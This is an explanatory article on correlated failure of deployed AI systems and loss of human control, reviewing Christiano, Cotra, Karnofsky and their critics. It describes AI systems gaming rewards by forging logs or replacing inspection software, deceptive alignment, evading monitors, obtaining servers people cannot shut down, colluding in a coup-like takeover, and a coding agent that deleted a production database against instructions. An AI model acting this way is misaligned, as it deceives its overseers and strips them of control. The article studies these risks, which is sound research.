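# Correlated failure of deployed AI systems and the loss of human control

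## What the argument says and what its terms mean

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. One argument in the field is that if companies and governments come to rely on AI to run infrastructure, enforce the law and monitor other AI, people could lose control when many of these systems fail together, even though people could have dealt with any one of the failures alone. This differs from the more familiar scenario of a single powerful machine that outwits its makers. Researchers disagree about whether people could lose control through joint failures and which conditions would make this more or less likely.

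The argument is set in a world with far more AI than today's. In that world, AI systems forecast demand on the power grid and decide which plants run. They operate the data centres that house them, write most new software and make most trades on the financial markets. Banks' fraud checks, regulators' inspections and police investigations also run on AI, because the activity being checked happens too fast and in too great a volume for people to follow. An engineer who wants to know whether the grid is healthy reads a summary one AI system wrote from measurements another collected. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes much the same setting in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, and expects it in good futures as well as bad ones.

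From there the argument takes five steps:

1. Companies and governments deploy AI so widely that it does most of the work in infrastructure, finance, software and security, including the work of monitoring other AI.
2. Acting jointly, these systems could override people, although no single one of them could, since the rest would block it or raise an alarm.
3. Many of them have a motive to do so, because training has left them misaligned, which means that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
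4. They fail at the same time, so the systems that people rely on to catch a failure are failing too.
5. People cannot recover, because the power, networks, software and police they would need for a repair depend on the systems that failed.

The conclusion follows only if all five steps hold. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about catastrophe arguments in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they argue that evidence for one step does not carry over to the others. The first two steps could come true even if every system worked as its owners wished. Misalignment alone is not enough either, because a lone misaligned system would face many other AI systems that could stop it. The argument therefore depends heavily on step four.

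### Failing together

Failures are correlated when several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Suppose that two monitoring systems each miss a fault in 1% of situations. If the misses are independent, both systems miss in 1% of 1% of situations, which is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. If they are fully dependent, so that whatever fools one also fools the other, both miss in 1% of situations and the second monitor has added nothing. For the cases in between, the chance that both fail is

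p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the failure rate of each system and ρ is the correlation, zero for independence and one for full dependence. A correlation of only 0.1 already gives 0.109%, about eleven times the independent figure.

Adding more monitors may not help much. Suppose each monitor fails in 1% of situations, including 0.1% in which a shared flaw disables every monitor, and that the remaining failures are independent. Such a flaw is a common cause, a single factor that makes several systems fail together. It makes three monitors all fail about once in a thousand situations, rather than the once in a million expected if they were independent, and thirty monitors would also all fail about once in a thousand. An operator who tested the monitors one at a time would find a 1% failure rate with or without the shared flaw. This matters for defence in depth, the practice of stacking several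 protections so that safety survives when some fail. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that its success depends on how correlated the protections' failures are.

"Failing together" can mean three things, which discussions of AI risk often confuse. First, two systems may simply make the same error. Two monitors on a power grid may both treat a forged sensor reading as normal and raise no alarm, though neither has any aim that conflicts with the operator's. Second, the systems may have the same unwanted aim. If training rewarded both monitors for keeping the number of reported faults low, both may now hide faults, and each would do so even if the other did not exist. Third, the systems may act in concert, so that what each does depends on what it predicts the other will do. For example, one monitor may hide a fault because it predicts that the other will stay silent. Researchers use the word "defect"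 for the extreme case, in which a system stops serving its human principals, the people or organisations it works for, and acts against their control.

None of these implies another. Systems that give the same wrong answers to test questions may have no unwanted aims. Two systems with the same aim can be rivals if that aim is to control a data centre that only one can have. Systems with different aims can still act together, as the members of a coup often do. The five-step argument requires unwanted aims and a reason for many systems to act on them at the same time. Measurements of shared errors provide only indirect evidence about these requirements.

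The 1% arithmetic also fits shared errors better than shared aims. A system with a hidden aim might pass every test and then fail exactly when failure would serve that aim. Its average failure rate would be very low and would give an operator almost no useful information.

### How systems come to share a fault

A modern AI model is a large neural network. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Copying the weights copies the model. An instance is one running copy, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. Instances can behave differently because they receive different inputs and because the software usually adds some randomness to their outputs.

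A base model is a large pre-trained model from which developers derive many products and agents through further training. Two products sold under different names by different companies may share a base model and inherit the same flaw from it. Researchers speak of a monoculture when many decisions depend on the same model, or on models built in much the same way. Systems can also have a common cause of failure without sharing any weights. Their developers may have used the same dataset or reward signal, or an outside shock such as a war or a cyberattack may hit them all at once.

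Saying that a system has "aims" need not imply that it has feelings or experiences. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as having goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and leaves aside whether it is conscious. The literature describes two main ways in which training might produce unintended aims.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by corrupting or gaming the measurement instead of doing the task. In much of AI training, the system tries an action, a person or a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding system that alters the tests so that faulty code passes therefore gets the same reward as one that writes good code, unless someone notices. In an extreme case, a system could secure its score by removing people's power to lower it.

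Deceptive alignment means that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can keep an unintended aim and act on it later. Training changes systems that score badly, so a system that has such an aim and understands its own training well enough could protect the aim by scoring well. During tests, it might look just like a system with the intended aim.

### From an outage to disempowerment

If all the AI systems on a power grid crash in one night, the resulting outage may kill people, but engineers are still in charge and can restart the grid. If the systems keep running and the engineers can neither redirect nor stop them, the engineers have lost control of them, though a government may still be able to cut off their electricity. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer events or to correct the AI systems it has built. A takeover is disempowerment that AI systems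 bring about by acting against human control, alone or jointly. An observer cannot tell which of these has happened from the size of the damage alone, because people may still be able to recover from a very large failure. A warning shot is a failure serious enough for people to notice and small enough for them to recover from.

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ widely in how much they require. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding system that wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any change. That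 incident arguably counts as a loss of control under the European definition, but it does not meet the 2025 report's additional requirement.

They also found the 2025 wording unclear about cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great expense. The next edition of that review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes the new text, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases an emergency plan on the distinction between the two. Authorities need ways to contain the systems and then remove the threat when recovery is possible, but only preparation beforehand can help when it is not. Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system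 works to undermine people, from accidental loss of control. The accidental kind includes groups of AI agents that interact faster than people can oversee them, so a joint failure could cause it even if no system had a hostile aim.

Several recent frameworks drop the single threshold and treat control as a matter of degree. For example, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss-of-control events, describes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. These events range widely, and according to the study, even a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails technically counts as one.

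Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call the mildest events "deviation", the damaging but containable ones "bounded" loss of control, and the maximally severe and permanent ones "strict". Their evidence is thin, since they drew 40 scenarios of lost control from the 130 works they reviewed, and only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a huge failure that ends in a week from a modest one that never ends. This is the distinction that matters most to the argument about correlated failure. They also excluded disempowerment as too uncertain. A cost scale would measure it poorly anyway, since people could stay rich while losing all say over their future.

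Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they ask who has it and at what level. A power company may lose control of one scheduling system and still keep supplying electricity by working manually. A town may lose its supply while the country as a whole copes. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what they depend on. Chin and colleagues also describe three mechanisms of disempowerment from work by Bales: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to obtain what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

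Safety engineers have a related idea, that control belongs to a whole structure of people, machines and rules. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They stress that the whole might become dangerous even if each AI system operates exactly as its training shaped it. In their survey of the literature, they distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They also distinguish a quick and open takeover from a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends with a triggering event. The five-step argument describes an active loss that comes quickly at the end, although the delegation in its first step may take years and look like passive loss.

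### Where researchers disagree

Christiano and others think that widely deployed AI systems could take over together once they would succeed by acting jointly. A second group expects competition, law and the conflicting interests of rival AI systems to keep failures isolated. Others accept that many systems may fail at once, but think that people will keep the decisive controls and recover. Some researchers argue that people could lose control by handing over one decision after another, without many systems ever failing at once.

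## The case that widely deployed AI systems could take over together

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, has argued that AI systems spread across the economy could take control from people by acting together. He set out the idea in the second half of a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. The first half describes a slower loss of control that requires no sudden failure. He returned to the idea of a joint takeover in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan and gave his most structured account of it in his 2023 talk. He considers it the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe, though far from the only one. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who worked together at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, have filled in parts of the argument that Christiano only sketched.

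### Why joint action would be enough

The argument starts with AI systems whose work is too complex for people to understand. An AI system that runs a warehouse may have seen far more data about warehouses than any person, and it acts faster than a person can follow. Today an engineer usually has to understand a business well before applying AI to it, but Christiano expects AI to do that work too. He doesn't think this lack of understanding is bad in itself. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody else does, but in his scenario only AI systems would understand it.

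The less people understand about what AI systems are doing, the more developers train them by rewarding measured results. A manager who can't judge a plan by reading it can still try it and count how many parcels arrive on time. Christiano compares this kind of training to selecting an organism for fitness without looking at how it makes decisions. As developers rely more on measurements, it matters more who or what controls them.

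Complexity is also why most monitoring and law enforcement passes to AI. Christiano expects the same of any war, because decisions in a conflict come quickly and the parties often complicate the situation on purpose. In the interview with Filan, he said AI would run most of the militaries that mattered unless people were really careful. He compared the position to having ten bad employees for every human alive. The employers would have nobody else to give the work to, and the workforce would be strong enough to stop them from taking the work back.

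Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He considers this the less controversial half of his case and expects it to be true even in good futures. In those futures, though, people let themselves become this vulnerable only after they are confident that the systems would not try, either because the evidence has shown the worry to be mistaken or because researchers have dealt with the problem.

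An audience member objected that people already live with this kind of dependence, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano replied that he was imagining the failure of a class of AI systems "produced in a certain way", not of all electronic devices. He expects it to become more and more plausible that the most sophisticated of these systems could take over. The common cause of the failure would be their shared method of training. The 2019 post adds that this failure, unlike an ordinary accident, would leave people facing capable AI systems that they probably could not get rid of.

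Karnofsky tried to show how little intelligence a joint takeover would require. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he leaves motives aside and asks readers to suppose that AI systems do coordinate against humanity, for whatever reason. He also supposes that they are no more capable than skilled people who work remotely. His case then rests on numbers. He assumes that training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing effort that went into training would therefore run

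10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ copy-seconds,

or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

The result depends on the ratio of two very uncertain numbers, which Karnofsky took from an earlier report by Cotra and adjusted to fit a system that arrives around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in that report's central estimate. Ten times as much would still leave 30 million copies, a very large workforce. But a large workforce would not by itself give AI systems soldiers or power stations, and people could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore spends much of his essay on how AI systems might get hold of computers that people could not shut down. They might use payment, deception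 or threats to get human allies to rent property for them, or fake a company's records so that its servers appeared to be busy with the company's work. He admits that these details are speculative.

He also considers the objection that a balance of power between many companies and governments, each with its own AI, would protect everyone. He answers that the balance would not help if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI against the total strength of humanity. That conditional claim is right, but the objection is largely a doubt about whether rival systems would coordinate at all, and he addresses this doubt only in a footnote suggesting that they might, for example, email one another. His essay supports the claim that AI systems could win if they acted together, but it gives no reason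 to expect that they would.

### Two reasons to want control

Christiano offers two motives. The first is reward hacking at the largest possible scale. In the interview he described an AI system that manages a company's logistics from a data centre. The data centre receives reports on how well deliveries went, and the developers later use them to train the system. A system that aims at good reports could get them by delivering on time or by tampering with the reports. Suppose it tampers, the developers find out, and they add the episode to the training data as an example of what not to do. The system may learn to concentrate on deliveries, or it may learn that if it tampers again, it must make sure nobody can ever record it. Both lessons fit the training data, and Christiano says he doesn't know which one training would produce.

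In the 2023 talk he arranged the possible forms of cheating on a scale. An AI system might flatter the person who rates it, write code that breaks the tests that person runs, forge the logs that record errors, or replace the software through which engineers inspect a server. Each step defeats a more thorough check than the one before. At the far end, AI systems collectively take away people's power to lower the score. Christiano does not expect to see AI systems climb this scale one step at a time. All the smaller forms are mistakes if people eventually discover and punish them, so a system that understood its position would skip them. (Whether developers would still get a usable warning is a separate dispute.)

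The second motive is deceptive alignment, in which the hidden aim might be something arbitrary, such as the system's own survival or a number in a register. The 2019 post treats this more broadly as "influence-seeking" behaviour. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking, and any that seek influence will do well on the training task once they are sophisticated enough, because doing well is how a system gains influence. Christiano was worried that very many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. He took some comfort from the fact that training improves a model by small changes, so a model might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he thought this comfort was limited, because at a later stage a small increase in influence-seeking could raise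 the score as much as a small improvement in the model's understanding of its task.

Selecting for good behaviour might not remove an influence-seeking system. If companies give more responsibility to AI systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Automated monitors could have the same problem if they were trained in a similar way. Christiano estimated in 2019 that influence-seeking would "very plausibly" appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

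In 2021 he called the second motive "radically more speculative" than the first and said its consequences would be more brutal. By 2023 he described both as plausible and said that having two made the overall story more plausible than having one.

The motives also lead to different kinds of alliance. If every system's goal is to make its own reports look good, they all gain when people lose access to the data centres, and each can achieve its goal without taking anything from the others. Systems with arbitrary goals, such as making paper clips or surviving, might have only one thing in common, which is that people are an obstacle to them. They could cooperate until people had lost control and then fight each other, so each has a reason to be cautious beforehand.

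### One model in many copies

Cotra worked through the motive step in more detail than Christiano did. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Magma trains Alex on a wide variety of hard tasks and rewards it largely according to human judgement. Cotra assumes that this method is enough to produce an extremely powerful model, that companies race ahead without pausing, and that they take only the most obvious safety measures. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

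Cotra's central idea is that Alex would learn to "play the training game". To do research on AI, Alex has to understand how people train models, and it would understand that it is one. Human raters make mistakes, so they sometimes rate a pleasing falsehood above the truth. Training therefore favours a model that looks as good as possible to its raters over one that is honest. More careful raters and more safety tests change what Alex must do to look good, but training still rewards looking good. A model that wanted to help people would face the same pressure and behave identically in the laboratory. Cotra concludes that good behaviour there gives very little evidence about which goal a model has.

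Magma then runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, and research speeds up until people can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. At this point taking control becomes the best way for Alex to get reward. A simple calculation shows why. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to a system, a failed attempt 0, and continued work for people r. If p is the chance of success, an attempt pays on average when

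p > r.

Cotra argues that r, the share of what a system could want that it already gets, has to stay below 1 for as long as people control the rewards, because training can improve a model only if better work can still earn more. The chance that a takeover succeeds, p, rises as the copies become more capable than the people around them. A system that already gets 95% of what it could want needs a better than 95% chance of success to gain from an attempt. Generous treatment would therefore delay an attempt but, on Cotra's assumptions, would not prevent one, since nothing stops p from rising further.

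She stresses that Alex would be generalising successfully, meaning that it would be applying what it learned in training to new situations. It learned to get high reward in the laboratory and keeps doing so outside. Larger models usually generalise better, so this danger would grow as models improved, whereas most everyday faults become rarer. She reaches the same conclusion for goals other than reward, because most goals are easier to pursue without a human overseer who can change them. If an attempt fails and Magma punishes it, Alex would probably learn to be more patient.

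Cotra reasons from incentives throughout and reports no experiment. The important feature for correlated failure is that Alex is one model, so every copy has the same goal, including copies that Magma might use as monitors. This makes a shared fault almost automatic, but Cotra thinks AI is more likely to develop gradually, with more specialised models and more division of labour between them. She says that possibly the most important complication is that other models nearly as capable as Alex might already exist. If so, people might use them to supervise Alex, and they might do the job better than people could. She doubts that this would be easy to turn into a workable plan, and she doesn't know how much time there would be to try. Her strongest conclusion applies to a world with much less variety among AI systems than she expects.

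### Why they would turn at the same time

In Christiano's scenario, each AI system does best by behaving well as long as the others would stop it from rebelling alone. Once the systems could win by rebelling together, they all lose this reason to behave well at the same time, even if their goals haven't changed. A misaligned system could therefore behave well for ten years and then rebel because the conditions around it had changed.

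His two accounts of what happens next differ in emphasis, and the one from 2019 stresses shocks. People would probably first lose the ability to recover during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when they are least able to respond. The shock would cause a few automated systems to malfunction, making the disturbance worse. More systems would then face conditions unlike any in their training and fail too. For instance, a program that learned to balance a power grid in ordinary winters might make large errors once half the country's factories had closed. Frightened people would also make mistakes. The incentives of influence-seeking systems would change too, because influence after the catastrophe would now be worth more to them than the goodwill of existing institutions.

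In 2023 Christiano compared the situation to a revolt or coup, with two stable outcomes. In one, people are more or less in control, and no AI system rebels because the others would crush it. In the other, people have lost control, and no system is deterred, because it expects the others to join in. He says an attempt makes sense for a system "if and only if" all the others will also try. He later softens this, adding that when takeover is easy, a small number of defecting systems could lead the rest to join. So the number of systems needed for a takeover falls as AI grows stronger relative to people.

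He lists several things that could trigger a takeover. A war would make it harder for people to notice and respond to problems. A few systems might misbehave and make the world visibly stranger, which would persuade other systems that people were about to lose control anyway. Systems might also send each other messages that the time had come. The first two are the shock and the cascade from the 2019 account, but the cascade now spreads mainly because systems change their predictions about one another.

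This difference affects what would count as evidence. Many of the failures in the cascade described in 2019 could be plain errors by systems with no unwanted aim, so tests of how AI copes with unfamiliar conditions are directly relevant. In the 2023 coup scenario, the systems choose to act, and one that handled every unfamiliar condition perfectly could still take part. To assess that scenario, researchers would need to know whether AI systems have aims that conflict with human control and whether they predict each other's behaviour well enough to act together. Christiano's 2021 interview describes a scenario between the two, with many systems "defecting at the same time" in a cascade that starts when a few of them begin to grab influence for themselves.

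The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the 2019 post that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make catastrophes harder to start. In the calculation above, their r is high. Ngo pointed out that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that nobody considers this likely because the leaders have no way to coordinate and make binding commitments.

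Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that such failures can happen without strong coordination. In China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders seized territory for themselves. Dai thought that today's leaders refrain mainly because a coup would gain them little. An AI system might have more to gain, especially if it expected people to take back the influence it already had. Ngo replied that much depends on how concentrated the power is. He thought a successful conspiracy would be difficult if each system were about as powerful as a company is now, and fairly easy if each were about as powerful as a country. Christiano's scenario is compatible with either case, so the exchange exposed a gap in it.

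The takeover might also be partial. In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined that AI systems might seize the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. When an audience member asked Christiano about a takeover confined to North Korea, he said he would be surprised by anything as dramatic as the loss of a whole country before a wider takeover. He did expect smaller local failures if some systems aimed only to control their own computer for half a minute.

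### Whether it would look like a war

Shulman's main complaint about the 2019 post was that its wording hid the violence. Readers could conclude that no robot armies were involved. He cited an article on the news site Vox as an example. In his view, an AI takeover would mean that AI controlled the means of force, and all effective military forces would be automated by then.

Christiano agreed that automated armies were an important part of the scenario and that he had understated the end state. But he did not expect a war between machines and a united humanity. He expected people to lose control soon after that became possible, and thought there were "easier ways to fail" than such a war. He also worried that talk of robot armies would make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they would only delay the problem. The post describes a quieter version in which a military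 leader gives an order and the automated forces ignore it. The government panics and tries to respond, but it relies on the same forces. A third commenter thought that AI systems might achieve most of the takeover by persuasion, with any fighting being between people.

These versions require very different things of the AI systems. They can ignore orders just by being in the chain of command, but to win a war they need factories, fuel and weapons that keep working after people turn against them. A reader who returned to the post later lowered their confidence in the scenario because the post did not say whether AI had to control the military or only basic infrastructure, or how closely the systems had to cooperate to keep people from disabling them one by one. The criticism is fair, though Christiano himself had said that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely.

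### How likely its proponents think it is

Christiano considers a takeover fairly plausible but not near-certain. In 2023 he told his audience that the chance of the outcomes he described was "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely". In a comment under the 2019 post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In 2021 he estimated the expected loss instead, and guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to total if people definitely failed at alignment as badly as possible.

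He also said in February 2023 that if every system trained with deep learning (the method behind modern neural networks) had revolted at that moment, people would "probably be OK". He added that this was not totally obvious and would depend on how cleverly the systems failed. Companies have since released far more capable systems and put them to much wider use, so his judgement may not apply to today's AI.

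The agreement among Christiano, Cotra and Karnofsky adds less support than three separate analyses would, because their essays are better read as one line of argument that several people have extended. Cotra says Christiano influenced her views on alignment more than anyone else, and that Shulman introduced her to many of the specific arguments. Karnofsky was her manager, took his numbers from her work, and refers readers to Christiano's post for this kind of scenario.

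### Which steps carry the weight

When his audience challenged individual steps, Christiano answered that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk. He sees most of them as making matters a little worse, which is easier to accept for some steps than for others.

The argument does not require complexity. Even if people understood every warehouse and data centre perfectly, developers might still reward AI for results because that works well, and the motive for tampering would remain. Either of the two motives is enough if it is widespread. The argument does not require an external shock either, since AI systems might become strong enough to take over without one, although Christiano thinks a crisis would probably come first.

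Wide deployment is harder to remove from the argument, because without it the scenario becomes the older one of a single system that escapes and grows. Karnofsky argues that a world with few AI systems could be even more dangerous, because an escaped system could copy itself onto idle computers and meet little competition. Christiano likewise says that with very fast progress the same basic problem would arise inside one AI laboratory. Both may be right about the risk, but evidence for the single-system scenario is not evidence that thousands of separately owned systems would fail together. Christiano's claim that most steps are removable is about AI risk as a whole, and it doesn't further support the case that widely deployed systems could take over together.

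A joint takeover requires that many systems share a motive and that each has some reason to expect enough others to act. Christiano supports the first requirement with an account of how developers train AI, and the second mostly with an analogy to a coup. The analogy is weakest as an explanation of how systems built by rival companies would come to trust one another to take part, given that a system that moves too early gets caught.

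The risk also depends on which systems take part. Christiano's central question includes the AI systems that do the monitoring and law enforcement, because their cooperation would turn scattered misbehaviour into a takeover. A small number of misaligned systems could be enough if they included the monitors and the forces that people would send to stop them. Even a thousand misaligned scheduling programs would be unlikely to succeed if the system monitoring them reported honestly to people who could still act.

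## The case that competition, law and rival AI systems keep failures apart

The joint takeover that Christiano describes would require the AI systems that watch other AI systems to stay silent or join in. Critics doubt that they would, because many different companies and governments would own these systems and use them against one another. A bank wants its fraud checks to catch a dishonest trading program, whoever built it. A company whose AI cheats customers risks losing them to a competitor whose AI exposes the cheating. If most systems gain by exposing a misaligned one, its failure stays isolated and people can deal with it. Versions of this argument differ in how much variety of aims they require, and one requires hardly any.

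### What economists know about unfaithful agents

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the case in his reply to Christiano, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He had already disputed the idea that one small AI system could improve itself and take over the world in a weekend, arguing that most innovation comes in small steps spread over many industries and places. Christiano's scenario involved no such leap, so Hanson drew instead on the economics of what goes wrong when people hire others to act for them.

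Economists call the person who hires the principal and the person who is hired the agent. The agent usually knows things that the principal can't see, such as how hard it has worked. This lets it collect more than the minimum it would have accepted, and the excess is its agency rent. Agency failure is the wider loss, in which the principal gets less of what it wanted than a perfectly faithful agent would have delivered.

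Hanson read Christiano as predicting that, as AI improved, these rents and losses would grow so fast that people would end up far worse off. He thought they would more plausibly grow roughly in line with everything else. Suppose a business produces 100 and its owner loses 10 of that to unfaithful managers. If better managers double both the output and the loss, the owner keeps 180 instead of 90. With output doubled, she would be worse off than before only if her loss rose from 10% of output to more than 55%. Hanson knew of no support in the economic literature for losses as large as those he thought Christiano feared.

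He said economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with cleverer advisers, and suspected the child would do better. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is different has to show why.

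Hanson also listed conditions that, according to the same literature, do make agency harder. Principals have more trouble when agents can easily coordinate, when other agents can't see what an agent is doing, and when each agent is hard to replace. Copies of one AI model are easy to replace, which should keep rents low. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who reviewed this literature in 2020 for its implications about AI risk, noted that a principal could hold an auction among otherwise identical agents and pick the one with the smallest incentive problem. But identical agents may also find it easiest to coordinate. Hanson's argument works best for AI systems similar enough to compete for the same job, but different enough in their aims that they would not band together against their employer.

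Christiano and Hanson disagreed about whether the economists' models apply. Christiano said economists would normally treat an agent's greater intelligence like better information, which is a standard source of agency problems, and that their models make both the principal and the agent perfectly rational. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He also said that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent exist and don't show huge extra rents. Carlier and Davidson searched for such models and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hardly anyone has studied the case that matters here, so economists' failure to find that smarter agents do more harm is weak evidence that such agents don't.

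Christiano also denied that his scenario required unusually high rents. He told Carlier and Davidson that ordinary rents would make AI systems better off as a group, and that people, until then the only superpower, would have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Economists study how much an agent can extract from a job, not what the agent later does with the money. If an employee bought a gun with her wages and shot her employer, the harm wouldn't count as an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature is consistent with AI systems earning some rents, but gives no evidence about whether they would use them in a conflict.

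Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would become rich mainly through agency rents, so competition could matter. If rival suppliers push those rents close to zero, AI systems can't save up for a takeover. They could still get power from the work itself, for example by running a country's air defences, even if they earn nothing from it. In Christiano's coup scenario, the positions that AI systems hold matter more than their savings.

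Averages may be the wrong measure. One reader of the exchange observed that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, whereas the worry is that at least one powerful system might be. The risk of correlated failure is the chance that many agents betray their principals at once, and nobody can calculate that from an average rent.

### Advisers who depose rulers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch with historical cases of young monarchs who were deposed. Richard III, the official protector of the boy king Edward V of England, deposed him and probably killed him. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. He argued that economists mostly study situations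 in which strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it.

Hanson replied that a few such cases hardly show that agency problems grow when agents are smarter. Another commenter said Armstrong had not made the useful comparison, which is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Both objections are fair, but neither refutes Armstrong's point about institutions. Hanson's conclusion depends on courts, police or rivals who can punish an unfaithful AI system.

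Carlier and Davidson thought this condition would probably hold as long as AI was in use, because people who found that they couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems would stop using them. That is a good answer to failures that come one at a time, but it is much less convincing for Christiano's scenario, in which enforcement seems to work until many systems defect together, and people may by then have nobody else to do the systems' work.

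Christiano changed Hanson's example in another way. He said the young monarch is in trouble when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose work has become too complex to follow. Hanson's example doesn't separate these two effects of competition: it protects the child when it is among advisers, but pushes the child to hand over more power when it is among kingdoms.

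### Whether many systems could keep a conspiracy together

While Hanson relied on existing institutions, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how people could arrange AI systems to make it hard for them to conspire. His argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) concerns systems that answer questions far better than people could. People might want help from such systems with problems as hard as AI safety, without trusting any of them. The obvious remedy is to have other AI systems check the answers. Drexler complains that many researchers dismiss this because they assume the checkers would inevitably collude with the systems they check.

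He replies that this is a claim about every possible arrangement of AI systems, so a single arrangement in which collusion fails is enough to refute it. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it succeeds even if some refuse | it fails unless all of them join |
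| the systems have similar histories and objectives | their histories differ and some have opposing objectives |
| any system can send messages to any other | information flows only through a few channels |
| they interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

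Developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Using several systems that propose rival answers tends to produce better answers, and separate critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that handles each question separately gives more stable results, and it has no memory for building up an understanding with other systems.

Independence matters for critics as it does for monitors. Twenty critics that each have a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive answer would all fail to do so about 1.2% of the time if they decided independently, but 80% of the time if they were copies that always made the same decision.

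Drexler expects developers to create differences in AI systems' aims deliberately, by giving the systems separate histories, separate information and opposing roles. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI. His argument could therefore hold even if every system were misaligned. It would be much weaker if training gave the critics the same unwanted aim as the systems they criticise, because their opposing roles would then hide a common interest.

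Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thought that even real differences between AI systems would not help. If twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, he wrote, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that people can get them to betray each other. The systems wouldn't need similar aims, because each could work out how the others were likely to reason and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People couldn't join the bargain because they would understand the systems too poorly.

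Drexler answers that systems clever enough to infer that others like them exist would also infer that judges and competitors unlike them exist, and would see that collusion was risky. He said that dismissing his approach would require something like a theorem, which Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce. Drexler's argument is stronger on the narrow point, since Yudkowsky accepted that some sets of superintelligent systems would not cooperate. Experiments are needed to find out how readily the systems that companies actually build would collude.

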